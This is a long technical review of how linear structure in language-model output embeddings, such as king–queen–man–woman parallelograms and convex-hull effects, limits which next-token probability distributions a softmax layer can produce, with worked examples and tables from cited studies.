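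An exact parallelogram remains exact under such a change, and parallel offsets remain parallel. The angle between non-parallel offsets and the length of the residual can both become almost anything. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) similarly describes the hypothesis as "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations they treat as the same. The useful quantity for the limit on outputs is h·ε, which does not change.

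To choose among the possible dot products, Park and colleagues require that concepts which can vary freely be at right angles. Gender and the choice between English and French can vary freely, because *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. English–French and English–Russian cannot, because a word would have to be French and Russian at once. The result is the "causal inner product". It still leaves some freedom, and they chose a simple version that compares offsets u and v by

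u · C⁻¹v,

where C is the covariance table of the output embeddings, which records how their entries vary together across the vocabulary. This amounts to rescaling the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, called whitening, and then taking the ordinary dot product. The derivation assumes that knowing one concept's value for a random word in the vocabulary reveals nothing about the other's.

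With this inner product, most of the 27 concept directions in LLaMA-2 were nearly at right angles to each other. The exceptions were directions for related concepts, such as the ten that involve verbs.

### Categories and hierarchies

Many concepts, such as *animal*, have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the theory to these concepts by giving each one a vector instead of only a direction. The vectors for a set of categories, such as mammals, birds and fish, are the corners of a polytope, a shape with flat sides. In a hierarchy, the vector for *animal* should be at right angles to the vector from *animal* to *mammal*. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and reported that these fitted the theory.

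If such a shape is a triangle or a tetrahedron, its corners are affinely independent, so it would not restrict outputs as a parallelogram does. Parallelograms arise when attributes combine, as royal and female do, not when a word must belong to one of several categories. But each vector in this study summarises a whole group of tokens, while the output layer scores each token separately, so the output vectors of four animal names could still be affinely dependent.

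*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a LessWrong post, disputes how much these results show about trained models. It repeats the hierarchy experiments with categories made of unrelated objects and finds the same right angles and polytopes. It also finds *joy* and *sadness* at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The same shapes appear even in an untrained table of random numbers.

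The post's explanation is that whitening pushes vectors towards right angles, and that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors is typically about 1/√2048 ≈ 0.02. This is a strong objection to treating right angles as evidence of separate concepts, which *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) does across languages. But it does not explain the parallel offsets in LLaMA-2, because random offsets would be nearly at right angles too.

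*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) explains the hierarchies differently. Its theory uses word co-occurrence to predict that the strongest directions in word2vec's vectors separate broad categories and weaker directions separate finer ones. The same pattern appeared in large language models. If this explanation is right, the approximate right angles are a by-product of word statistics, as the parallelograms are in the theories of word2vec.

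### Words that have no single output embedding

Only tokens have output embeddings. If a model splits a word into several tokens, no single vector represents it in the output layer, and it cannot be the corner of a parallelogram there. Suppose a model split *queen* into *qu* and *een*. The embedding for *qu* would also have to fit *question* and *quick*, so there would be little reason for it to complete a parallelogram with *king*, *man* and *woman*. The probability of the whole word would be

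P(queen) = P(qu) · P(een, given qu),

and the two factors would come from different hidden states. The model could still have trouble ranking *qu* against *king* and *woman*, but the analogy would no longer predict it.

Park and colleagues used only words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2, so their results don't cover rarer or longer words that are split into several tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) lists this restriction among the limits of their method. Newer models tend to have larger vocabularies, which can give more words their own token, so splitting probably rules out fewer parallelograms in them than in LLaMA-2, at least for common English words.

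### Embeddings in a narrow cone

Yao and Xu's formula also suggests that output embeddings can crowd into a narrow cone. A rare token is almost never the next token, so the first sum has very few terms. The second sum pushes the embeddings of all rare tokens in roughly the same direction, away from an average of the hidden states. Yao and Xu cite 2019 papers by Gao and colleagues and by Ethayarajh on such uneven spread, called anisotropy, and a 2021 paper by Cai and colleagues that found vectors are spread evenly within clusters.

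This conflicts with Arora and colleagues' explanation of parallelograms, which assumes that word vectors are spread evenly. But a cone does not by itself break a parallelogram. For example, man = (2, 1) and woman = (1, 2) have a cosine of 0.8. Adding (20, 20) to every embedding raises the cosine to 0.999, but the offset is still (−1, 1) and the probabilities do not change. The shift makes all words look similar, so it distorts cosines and the nearest-word test more than it distorts the offsets.

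Crowding is more serious if it also makes the differences between tokens tiny. Four almost identical embeddings nearly satisfy the parallelogram equation whatever the words mean, because all their offsets are short. The model then cannot easily distinguish the four tokens, which is a different failure from confusing the corners of an analogy.

### Features with more than one dimension

Some concepts do not correspond to a single direction. Karkada and colleagues found the months arranged in a circle, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites research on other curved shapes in language models. Jiang and colleagues mention that an abstract concept may need several dimensions, which could explain the low cosines in LLaMA-2.

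Such features are evidence against analogies with equal offsets, but not against affine dependence. Any four points in a plane are affinely dependent, so months on a flat circle would be more tightly constrained than four words in general position. Similarly, if gender needed two dimensions, the offsets for *king*–*queen* and *man*–*woman* could point in different directions, making the four words affinely independent. But three offsets in a plane are always linearly dependent, so adding *actor* and *actress* would give an affine dependence among the six words. In practice, weaker dimensions would make these dependences approximate too.

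### Evidence from current open models

Recent studies of open models have mostly not measured how closely analogies fit a parallelogram. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared the positions of 301 words along 28 semantic directions in Gemma-3, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, but did not compare the offsets within analogies. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) tested analogies with several rules for choosing an answer, but these rules do not measure the size of the residual.

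*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) tested sums and differences of vectors for whole sequences and sentences. In models trained on short lists of numbers, taking the vector for (2, 1, 7), subtracting the vector for (3, 1, 0) and adding the vector for (3, 5, 0) gave a result closest to the vector for (2, 5, 7). Such analogies worked 99.2 percent of the time. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 complete word analogies and measured how well the answers fitted parallelograms among GloVe's vectors, not the models' output embeddings.

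*ICA Lens* (2026) comes closest to the original example. It splits the token embeddings of Qwen 3.5 2B into interpretable components. *King* and *queen* share a component for royalty, and *queen* has a strong one for female words. But *king* also has a component for the letter K, and *queen* has one for the letter Q. The offset between them therefore includes a spelling difference that there is no reason to expect between *man* and *woman*, so the two offsets would differ even if both represented gender in the same way. The study did not compare the offsets, and its results apply to the output layer only if the model uses the same embedding table there.

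None of these studies tests whether analogy quadruples form parallelograms among the output embeddings of a current model. The most direct evidence is Chang and McCallum's eigenvalues for GPT-2, GPT-J and T5, and Park and colleagues' offsets for LLaMA-2. The test could be done without access to the embeddings, because the probabilities of *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* give h·ε for any text. If the parallelogram were exact, h·ε would be zero for every text.

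## Why a parallelogram rules out some next-word distributions

Suppose that the output embeddings of four words satisfy king + woman = queen + man exactly. Taking the dot product of both sides with a hidden state h gives

h·king + h·woman = h·queen + h·man.

Each term is a logit, so the logits of *king* and *woman* have the same sum as the logits of *queen* and *man*. If *king* and *woman* both had higher logits than *queen* and *man*, their sum would be larger. No hidden state can therefore rank both *king* and *woman* above the other two words.

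The argument has four premises:

1. The model scores all tokens with a single hidden state.
2. A token's logit is the dot product of the hidden state and the token's output embedding.
3. The output embeddings are the same for every text.
4. Four of them form an exact parallelogram.

*King* and *woman* are good alternatives in the jester's sentence but not in most others. Under the third premise, the model can't move their embeddings for that one sentence, a problem that *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) also emphasizes. The first three premises describe the standard output layer, but the fourth is at best approximately true of real embeddings. More layers, more training data or a longer hidden state can change h, but the sums are equal for every h.

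The limit applies to both diagonals of the parallelogram because the argument does not use their lengths, although Chang and McCallum state it only for the longer diagonal in their introduction. They also explain the limit by distance, saying that the hidden state should be close to the midpoint of *king* and *woman*, which is also the midpoint of *queen* and *man*. This picture is helpful, but logits are dot products, not distances, and a hidden state exactly at the midpoint can make *queen* the most likely of the four words.

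### The possible orders

Equal sums restrict the whole order of the four words. If *king* has the highest logit, *woman* must have the lowest. *King* is above *queen*, so *man* must be above *woman* by the same amount, and *king* is above *man*, so *queen* must be above *woman*. A parallelogram therefore allows only 8 of the 24 orders, those with diagonally opposite words in first and last place. Four points in a plane with no parallel lines between them allow 12 orders, and four points that do not lie in one plane allow all 24. Chang and McCallum connect their work to a 1967 paper by Cover that counts such orders for any number of points and dimensions.

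For a version of the jester's sentence that mentions the king before the woman, Chang and McCallum's slides give *woman* a probability of 0.5, *queen* 0.2 and *man* 0.1, and don't list *king*. That order is possible with an exact parallelogram, but the order in their paper (*king*, *queen*, *woman*, *man*) is not, because if *king* comes first, *woman* has to come last.

Common ways of adjusting a model's output do not remove the limit. Dividing all logits by the same number, called the temperature, makes sampling more or less random but keeps the sums equal. Dropping all words below some probability does not remove it either, because any cut-off that keeps both *king* and *woman* also keeps at least one of *queen* and *man*.

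### Equal products of probabilities

The exponential in the softmax turns equal sums into equal products, and both sides contain the same divisor twice, so

P(king)·P(woman) = P(queen)·P(man).

The other words in the vocabulary can take any share of the probability without affecting this equality.

Suppose that *king* and *woman* each have probability p. The product of the probabilities of *queen* and *man* is then p². Two positive numbers whose product is p² add up to at least 2p, so the total probability of the four words is at least 4p. This total cannot exceed 1, so p is at most 1/4.

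If *king* and *woman* have different probabilities, the same reasoning gives

√P(king) + √P(woman) ≤ 1.

| P(king) | Highest possible P(woman) | *Queen* and *man*, each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.135 | 0.232 |
| 0.50 | 0.086 | 0.207 |
| 0.70 | 0.027 | 0.137 |
| 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

An edge pair has no such limit because its two words are on opposite sides of the equation, which stays balanced if both probabilities rise by the same factor. For example, *king* and *queen* can have probability 0.49 each if *man* and *woman* have 0.01 each, since both products are then 0.0049.

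If the next word is *king* half the time and *woman* the other half, the best possible perplexity is 2. An exact parallelogram raises it to 4, the same as giving *king*, *woman*, *man* and *queen* equal probability.

### Royalty and gender as independent choices

Among the four words, the products are equal exactly when royalty and gender are independent, meaning that learning the next word is royal does not change the probability that it is female. If the next word must come from an edge pair such as *king* and *queen*, royalty is fixed and gender can vary, which is compatible with independence. If it could be either *king* or *woman*, each attribute determines the other, so they are not independent. A model with an exact parallelogram can match the overall shares of royal and female words, but it must treat the two attributes as independent.

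This makes it possible to check a claim about bias. Chang and McCallum suggest that if 60 percent of the characters in the training text are male, the limit might force a model to give male characters more than 60 percent, because it would make *king* much more likely than *woman*. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.6 for *king* and 0.4 for *woman*. The distribution with the lowest loss that an exact parallelogram allows is then:

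| | Male | Female | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal | *king* 0.36 | *queen* 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Not royal | *man* 0.24 | *woman* 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

Male words still get 60 percent of the probability. *King* is now 2.25 times as likely as *woman*, instead of 1.5 times, but the probabilities of *queen* and *man* offset this. A model may well exaggerate the male share, but the parallelogram alone does not require it to.

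More attributes bring more restrictions. Suppose that *prince*, *princess*, *boy* and *girl* add the attribute young, and that the eight words are the corners of a box whose opposite edges are all equal and parallel. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* proves that m yes-or-no attributes, with a word for every combination, produce 2^m − m − 1 independent dependences when the vectors encode the attributes exactly in as few dimensions as possible. All of these dependences follow from parallelograms. Eight probabilities that add up to 1 normally have seven degrees of freedom, but the four dependences for three attributes leave only three, one for each attribute. *King* and *girl* differ in all three attributes, so if they were equally likely, neither could have a probability above 1/8.

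### A worked example and the XOR problem

Let the first number in each embedding be 1 for royal words and the second 1 for female words. This gives man = (0, 0), woman = (0, 1), king = (1, 0) and queen = (1, 1). With only these four words in the vocabulary, several hidden states give these probabilities:

| Hidden state | *king* | *woman* | *queen* | *man* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.497 | 0.003 | 0.497 | 0.003 |
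| (5, −5) | 0.987 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| (5, 5) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.987 | 0.000 |
| (−5, −5) | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.987 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.387 | 0.143 |
| (0, 0) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A positive first number raises the score of *king*, and a positive second number raises the score of *woman*. Both raise the score of *queen*, so *queen* ranks first when both numbers are positive, even at (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of *king* and *woman*. When both numbers are negative, *man* ranks first. *King* and *woman* reach their highest shared probability at (0, 0), where every word is equally likely.

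This is the XOR problem, a known limit of perceptrons, the single-layer neural networks of the 1950s and 1960s. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. *King* is royal but not female and *woman* is female but not royal, so "king or woman" is the XOR of the two attributes. A perceptron can only separate points with a straight line, or a flat surface in more dimensions. No line has *king* and *woman* on one side and *queen* and *man* on the other, because the two diagonals cross. A line can separate 14 of the 16 subsets of the four corners from the remaining corners, all except the two diagonal pairs.

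Single attributes are much easier to separate. *Exact semantic readout from compressed vector representations* tested this with GloVe and word2vec vectors, using categories from a dictionary database and features that people list for everyday objects. For the median property, a linear score ranked a word with the property above a word without it about 95 percent of the time. But no linear score could give exactly 1 to every word with a property and exactly 0 to every other word, so the vectors do not form perfect boxes.

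Adding a layer normally solves XOR because the layer can move the four points before the line separates them. A language model still ends in a perceptron, however many layers it has. Those layers compute the hidden state, which determines the direction of the line, but they can't move the points, which are the fixed output embeddings.

### Other linear dependences

Chang and McCallum generalise the argument to any set of words with linearly dependent output embeddings. Moving terms across the equals sign makes all the weights positive:

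b₁·u₁ + b₂·u₂ + … = c₁·v₁ + c₂·v₂ + …

Suppose the weights on the left add up to B, the weights on the right add up to C, and B is at least as large as C. Then, for any positive threshold τ, no hidden state gives every word on the left a logit of at least τ and every word on the right a logit below τ (their Lemma 1).

The proof is by contradiction. If such a hidden state existed, the weighted sum of the logits on the left would be at least B·τ, and the one on the right would be less than C·τ. Since B ≥ C and τ is positive, B·τ is at least C·τ, so the left sum would be larger than the right. But the two sums must be equal.

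The step from B ≥ C to B·τ ≥ C·τ fails if τ is negative, unless B and C are equal. An example from Chang and McCallum's poster shows what can go wrong:

UMass = 0.2·University + 0.2·Massachusetts

Here B is 1 and C is 0.4. If *University* and *Massachusetts* both have a logit of 1, *UMass* has a logit of 0.4 and ranks last, as the lemma requires. If they both have a logit of −1, *UMass* has a logit of −0.4 and ranks first. The dependence therefore prevents the model from ranking *UMass* above the other two words only when the logit of *UMass* is positive.

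In a parallelogram, B and C are both 2, so the sign of the logits doesn't matter. The same is true of every affine dependence, because its weights sum to zero and so have equal totals when the negative terms are moved to the other side. The words on one side then can't all outrank every word on the other. For example, if all + of = 2·the, *the* can't rank above both *all* and *of*, or below both.

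Theorem 1 applies the lemma to a set of words without specifying the dependence. If the nonzero output embeddings of N words are linearly dependent and all lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, some subset of the words cannot all have positive logits higher than the logits of all the others. Lying on one side means that some hidden state h₀ gives every word in the set a positive logit. The dependence must then have both positive and negative weights, because positive logits multiplied by weights of only one sign could not sum to zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives the equation in the lemma, and the words on the side with the larger total weight are the subset that cannot all have positive logits higher than the rest.

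The parallelogram argument doesn't require this condition either. The vectors king = (1, −1), woman = (−1, 1), queen = (1, 1) and man = (−1, −1) surround the origin, so no hidden state gives all four a positive logit. Theorem 1 therefore does not apply, but the equal-sum argument still does. Adding (2, 2) to every vector would move them all to one side of the origin without changing any probability.

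Chang and McCallum believe that words that should rank highest rarely have negative logits. If some of these words had positive logits and others negative, words similar to those with positive logits would probably have positive logits too, and would outrank the ones with negative logits. If all of them had negative logits, so would the rest of the vocabulary, and words with short embeddings would tend to rank highest because their logits are closest to zero. That would reverse the model's usual preferences among words.

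This plausibly describes some models, but adding the same vector to every output embedding can change the signs of the logits without changing any prediction. For dependences that are not affine, whether Theorem 1 applies can depend on such a shift. The argument that a dependence limits the probabilities a model can output is much stronger for parallelograms and other affine dependences.

### Inexact parallelograms

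When the parallelogram is inexact, the two sums of logits differ by h·ε, the dot product of the hidden state and the residual. The divisor in the softmax cancels as before, so

log [P(king)·P(woman) / (P(queen)·P(man))] = h·ε.

The larger h·ε is, the more likely *king* and *woman* can both be. If they are equally likely, each can have a probability of at most 1 / (2 + 2·exp(−h·ε/2)).

| h·ε | Highest equal probability of *king* and *woman* | Best perplexity on a 50:50 choice |
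|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 4.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.262 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 0.311 | 3.21 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 2.74 |
| 4.4 | 0.450 | 2.22 |
| 6 | 0.476 | 2.10 |

If a model gives *king* and *woman* a probability of 0.45 each and *queen* and *man* 0.05 each, the product of the first two probabilities (0.2025) is 81 times the product of the other two (0.0025). The natural logarithm of 81 is about 4.4.

The dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. Chang and McCallum give an example in which the hidden state has a length of at most 20 and the residual a length of 0.01, so h·ε is at most 0.2, which raises the limit only from 0.25 to 0.262. But on the jester's sentence, GPT-2's h·ε is about 2.5, more than twelve times the example's maximum. The lengths in the example illustrate the theorem but are a poor guide to how closely GPT-2's embeddings fit a parallelogram.

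Their Theorem 2 covers any approximate dependence. Suppose that

w₁ = a₂·w₂ + … + a_N·w_N + ε,

where the weights are neither all zero nor all negative, the residual is shorter than some number e, and hidden states have a length of at most r. The theorem states that the words can be divided into two groups so that, for any threshold τ of at least r·e, no hidden state gives the first group logits of at least (1 + δ)·τ and the second group logits below τ. The margin δ is 2 divided by one plus the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

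For woman = queen + man − king + ε, the three weights each have an absolute value of 1, so δ is 2/4 = 0.5. With the lengths from the example, the lowest threshold is 0.2. *King* and *woman* then cannot both have logits of at least 0.3 while *queen* and *man* both have logits below 0.2. If they did, the logits of *king* and *woman* would add up to at least 0.6, but the logits of *queen* and *man* plus h·ε would add up to less than 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, and the equation requires these two sums to be equal.

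Theorem 2 is useful because it is general, but for a parallelogram the direct calculation gives a much tighter limit. At a threshold of 10, the theorem only rules out logits of 15 or more for *king* and *woman* when *queen* and *man* are below 10. It allows logits of 14 for *king* and *woman* and 9.9 for *queen* and *man*, which would make *king* about 60 times as likely as *queen*. With the same lengths, the equation for h·ε keeps the average logit of *king* and *woman* no more than 0.1 above that of *queen* and *man*.

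The same calculation applies to another example from Chang and McCallum's slides, in which two embeddings are nearly identical. If woman = man + ε and h·ε is at most 0.2, *woman* can be at most 1.22 times as likely as *man* in any text.

### Using a small residual

Only an exact parallelogram makes the jester's distribution strictly impossible. If there is even a small residual, a hidden state that points along it can in principle produce the distribution. Chang and McCallum accept this but argue that such a hidden state could give other words the wrong probabilities, so models may not learn to use it.

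Adding a third coordinate to the toy embeddings shows the problem. Let *king* = (1, 0, 0.05), *woman* = (0, 1, 0.05), *queen* = (1, 1, 0) and *man* = (0, 0, 0). The residual ε is then (0, 0, 0.1). The hidden state h = (0, 0, 44) makes h·ε equal to 4.4 and gives the four words the desired probabilities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. But if the vocabulary also contains an unrelated word, *table*, with the embedding (0, 0, 0.1), its logit is 4.4, while those of *king* and *woman* are 2.2. This makes *table* about nine times as likely as either of them.

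When the residual is small, the hidden state must be large in that direction, and every word whose embedding extends even slightly further in the same direction becomes more likely than the intended words. The model could use its other dimensions to make *table* less likely again, but in a real vocabulary, tens of thousands of words might need such a correction. How hard this is depends on the number of dimensions and the arrangement of the other embeddings, as well as the length of ε.

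### The size of the hidden state

An exact parallelogram makes the two sums of logits equal however long the hidden state h is. With an inexact parallelogram, h·ε could become arbitrarily large if the length of h had no limit, so Theorem 2 assumes a maximum. Chang and McCallum justify this assumption by arguing that very large hidden states would make training unstable.

A firmer reason is that language models normalise the vector just before the output layer, which places it on a sphere, as *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) explains. According to *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026), vectors with D numbers all have a length of √D after normalisation. This is about 28 for GPT-2 Small's 768 numbers and 64 for a model with 4,096. The model then multiplies each number by a learned value, called the gain, which usually stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid.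 The gains are the same for every text, so the hidden state has a fixed maximum length, even when a sentence is ambiguous.

This maximum is not very restrictive by itself. Ignoring the gains, a hidden state of length 64 that points entirely along ε reaches an h·ε of 4.4 with a residual of length 0.07, but it then carries no other information about the next word. If only a tenth of the hidden state's length lies along ε, the residual must have length 0.69 to reach the same value. A hidden state of length √D in a random direction has an h·ε of about the length of ε. A model with a short residual therefore has to learn to align its hidden states with ε to make h·ε large.

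### Bias terms

In models with bias terms, such as BERT, the logarithm of the ratio of products for an exact parallelogram equals

bias(king) + bias(woman) − bias(queen) − bias(man)

instead of zero. Biases can therefore favour one diagonal, but they favour it equally in every text. If the four biases add up to 4.4 in this way, the model can give *king* and *woman* 0.45 each. In a sentence that calls for *queen* or *man*, however, it can then give these two words no more than 0.05 each if they are equally likely. It also can't make all four words equally likely in any text.

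Some models add a learned vector to the hidden state after normalising it. This also changes each token's logit by a fixed amount, but that amount is the dot product of the vector with the token's embedding. If the parallelogram is exact, these changes add up to the same total for the two tokens on each diagonal, so the limit doesn't change.

### Why ambiguous sentences break the pattern

Dividing both sides of the equality of products by P(queen)·P(woman) gives

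P(king) / P(queen) = P(man) / P(woman).

This is the ratio condition, the regularity that produces parallelograms, applied to every text separately. The jester's sentence violates it because the target probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05 give two different ratios, 9 and 1/9.

Chang and McCallum's slides describe this as a contradiction between learning the analogy structure and being able to rank the next words in any order. The two conflict completely only if the parallelogram is exact. A model could keep most of the structure and add a direction that separates *king* and *woman* from *queen* and *man*. This direction represents the product of royal and female, which is missing from PMI when the two attributes affect co-occurrence independently. Ordinary word statistics therefore provide little training signal for it.

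Ambiguous sentences give the model a reason to make h·ε nonzero, but the sign depends on the sentence. It must be positive when the next word could be "king" or "woman", and negative when it could be "queen" or "man". If both kinds of sentence are equally common, no fixed bias can help, and the model has to recognise which pair fits the text and move the hidden state along ε in the matching direction.

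## Limits that come from the number of dimensions

A parallelogram restricts the probabilities of four words, even if the hidden state has thousands of numbers. Output layers have other limits because the hidden state has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens. Researchers discuss all of these limits under the name "softmax bottleneck", but the limits rule out different outputs, and adding dimensions affects them differently.

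### The rank of a table of log-probabilities

In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) considered a table with a row for every context and a column for every token, where each entry is the logarithm of the token's true probability in that context. They asked when a model with D-dimensional hidden states can reproduce the whole table.

The model's logits form a table of rank at most D. The softmax turns them into log-probabilities by subtracting the logarithm of each row's divisor from every entry in that row. This changes each row by a multiple of (1, 1, …, 1), so the log-probabilities have rank at most D + 1. If the table of true log-probabilities has a higher rank, the model gets at least one context wrong, however powerful its earlier layers are.

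Suppose that a language has only four words and four kinds of text:

| What the text calls for | *king* | *queen* | *man* | *woman* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A royal word | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A female word | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| *King* or *woman* | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Any of the four | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The logarithms of these probabilities form a table of rank 4, so a model needs at least three dimensions to match them all. A model with two dimensions can match the last row and any two of the others. Its embeddings form the usual parallelogram if the unmatched row is the one for *king* or *woman*. If the row for female words is unmatched instead, the embeddings form a square with *king* and *woman* at adjacent corners.

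With three dimensions, the model can produce all four rows using the embeddings king = (1, −1, 1), queen = (1, 1, −1), man = (−1, −1, −1) and woman = (−1, 1, 1), which are the corners of a tetrahedron. Three dimensions are not enough by themselves, because the model would still fail on the row for *king* or *woman* if the four embeddings formed an exact parallelogram.

The rank bound applies to every choice of embeddings, but only to many contexts taken together. It doesn't rule out any single distribution, because even a model with D = 1 can output any distribution without zeros if each word's embedding is the logarithm of that word's probability. Only some embeddings contain an exact parallelogram, but those that do can't produce the jester's distribution in any context.

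Whether the bound matters depends on the rank of real language, which nobody can measure directly because the true probabilities are unknown. Yang and colleagues hypothesized that this rank is high. They argued that context changes predictions in subtle ways. For example, *north* often comes before *Korea* in news about international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. They also doubted that a few hundred basic meanings could combine to give all others. As further evidence, they reported that their higher-rank output layer, the mixture of softmaxes, predicted text better.

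The first two arguments are only intuitions, and rank is a crude measure because tiny random changes can give a table full rank while leaving it very close to a table of low rank. The size of the unavoidable error matters more, and it may be small. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that a freely fitted table of rank 2,560 matched a sample of next-token distributions much better than trained models did.

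Yang and colleagues rejected the obvious remedy of adding dimensions because a hidden state as long as the vocabulary would require an enormous output table, which could easily overfit the training text. At the time, hidden states had a few hundred numbers, and making them longer had not helped. Hidden states in current models have thousands of numbers.

### Getting the most likely word right

Godey and Artzi proved that, despite the rank bound, two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability, to any desired precision and for any vocabulary size.

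In two dimensions, all output embeddings can lie on a circle around the origin. A hidden state that points at one of them ranks that token first. As the hidden state's length grows from zero, the token's probability rises from an equal share towards 1, so for any target probability in between, some length produces it.

The choice of second most likely token is more limited, because it is always one of the first token's two neighbours on the circle. *King* and *woman* could be the top two only if they were next to each other. More dimensions allow more combinations. Godey and Artzi cite a 2026 paper by Basri and Jacobs that extends their result from the top token to longer lists of likely tokens.

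Training may still fail to find such a solution. Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text repeats one randomly chosen token, and trained models with 576 dimensions on it. The models learned the language when its vocabulary was small, but with the largest vocabulary, 131,072 tokens, they failed at every learning rate tried. Godey and Artzi attribute this failure to the output layer, which compresses the training signal on its way back to the earlier layers. Adding dimensions also reduces this problem.

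### Words inside the convex hull

The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them all. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved that a word whose output embedding lies inside the hull of the others can never be the most likely next word.

Their proof uses a flat boundary through an interior word's embedding, at right angles to the hidden state. Words beyond the boundary, in the direction of the hidden state, have higher logits than the interior word. There is always at least one such word, because if all the others were on or behind the boundary, the interior word would be on the surface of the hull.

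The same result follows from an affine dependence. An interior embedding is a weighted average of the embeddings at the hull's corners. Its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it cannot be larger than the largest of them.

Suppose that word A is at (0, 0) and three other words are at (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, −3), so A is in the middle of the triangle they form. A's logit is always zero. The other three logits add up to zero for any hidden state, so at least one of them is as high as A's or higher. A's probability is never above 0.25, and it reaches 0.25 only when all four words are equally likely. If A moves to (3, 3), outside the triangle, the hidden state (2, 2) gives it a probability of 0.995.

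Rare words often have short embeddings, which are more likely to lie inside the hull. Demeter and colleagues give the example of "the United States of America". If the embedding of *America* lay inside the hull, the model could never give the word a probability above one half, even after "the United States of", because some other word would always be at least as probable. A trigram model, which predicts each word from counts of three-word sequences, has no such limit.

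When four word embeddings form a parallelogram, none of them lies inside the convex hull of the other three, so each of the four words can rank first. The parallelogram only restricts which words can rank highly together.

Demeter and colleagues looked for interior words in two small recurrent language models trained on Wikipedia articles. One was AWD-LSTM, which has a standard output layer, and the other used a mixture of softmaxes. For the 500 words in each group that reached the highest probabilities, they averaged the highest probability each word ever got in the training text:

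| Model | Dimensions | Words classed as interior | Average for interior words | Average for other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 50 | 6,155 | 0.004% | 44.3% |
| AWD-LSTM | 100 | 5,205 | 0.018% | 89.2% |
| AWD-LSTM | 200 | 2,064 | 0.113% | 99.0% |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 50 | 4,631 | 0.4% | 76.5% |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 100 | 4,371 | 8.6% | 92.9% |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 97.3% |

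The trigram model's averages were between 12.5 and 30.9 percent, so most of these interior words have contexts where they are fairly predictable. In the 100-dimensional mixture model, adding the trigram model's predictions where an interior word was likely cut the perplexity on interior words in new text from 645.6 to 306.7, but overall perplexity fell only from 67.4 to 67.0.

The counts of interior words are much less reliable. The standard way to compute a convex hull was too slow above ten dimensions, so Demeter and colleagues used an approximate search that looks, for each word, for a direction in which no other word extends further. They set the search's adjustable angle to the lowest value that classed at least 1,000 words as interior. In a check with ten dimensions, nearly all the words it classed as interior were interior, but it found only 68 percent of the interior words. They could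 not check it with 50 or more dimensions. The average of 40 percent in the last row also looks too high for words whose probability should never be much above 50 percent.

Short embeddings probably also explain part of the difference. Among words with embeddings of similar length in the 100-dimensional mixture model, the highest probability averaged 1.4 percent for interior words and 4.1 percent for the others.

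### An exact search for words that never rank first

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, developed a test that determines definitively whether a word can rank first. The test also handles bias terms, which can let a word inside the hull rank first or prevent a word on the hull from doing so.

The test starts with a quick search that uses the target word's own output embedding as the hidden state and checks which word ranks first. If another word does, the search reflects the hidden state across the boundary where the two words tie, which puts the target word ahead of the other, and checks again. It repeats this for up to 2,500 steps. If the target word ever ranks first, the current hidden state proves that the word can rank first.

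If the search fails, the next step is linear programming, which is slower. For the target word to score higher than every other word, the hidden state must satisfy one linear inequality for each other word. Linear programming either finds a hidden state that satisfies them all or proves that none exists. Grivas and colleagues allowed each number in the hidden state to be anywhere from −100 to 100.

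| Models | Number tested | Models with tokens that can never rank first |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, GPT-2) | 7 | 0 |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 13 |
| Edinburgh translation models | 82 | 0 |
| Bergamot translation models | 25 | 0 |
| FAIR translation models | 4 | 0 |

The language models were also the easiest to check, needing fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformer language models and found no affected words.

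The Arabic-to-English translation model had the most affected tokens, 184. Across the 13 models, most affected tokens were single characters or garbled fragments. Only two were word stems, *erecti* and most of the Russian word for "preliminary", and both came from unusual ways of splitting words. The models can build the same words from other tokens, so the effect on translations is probably negligible.

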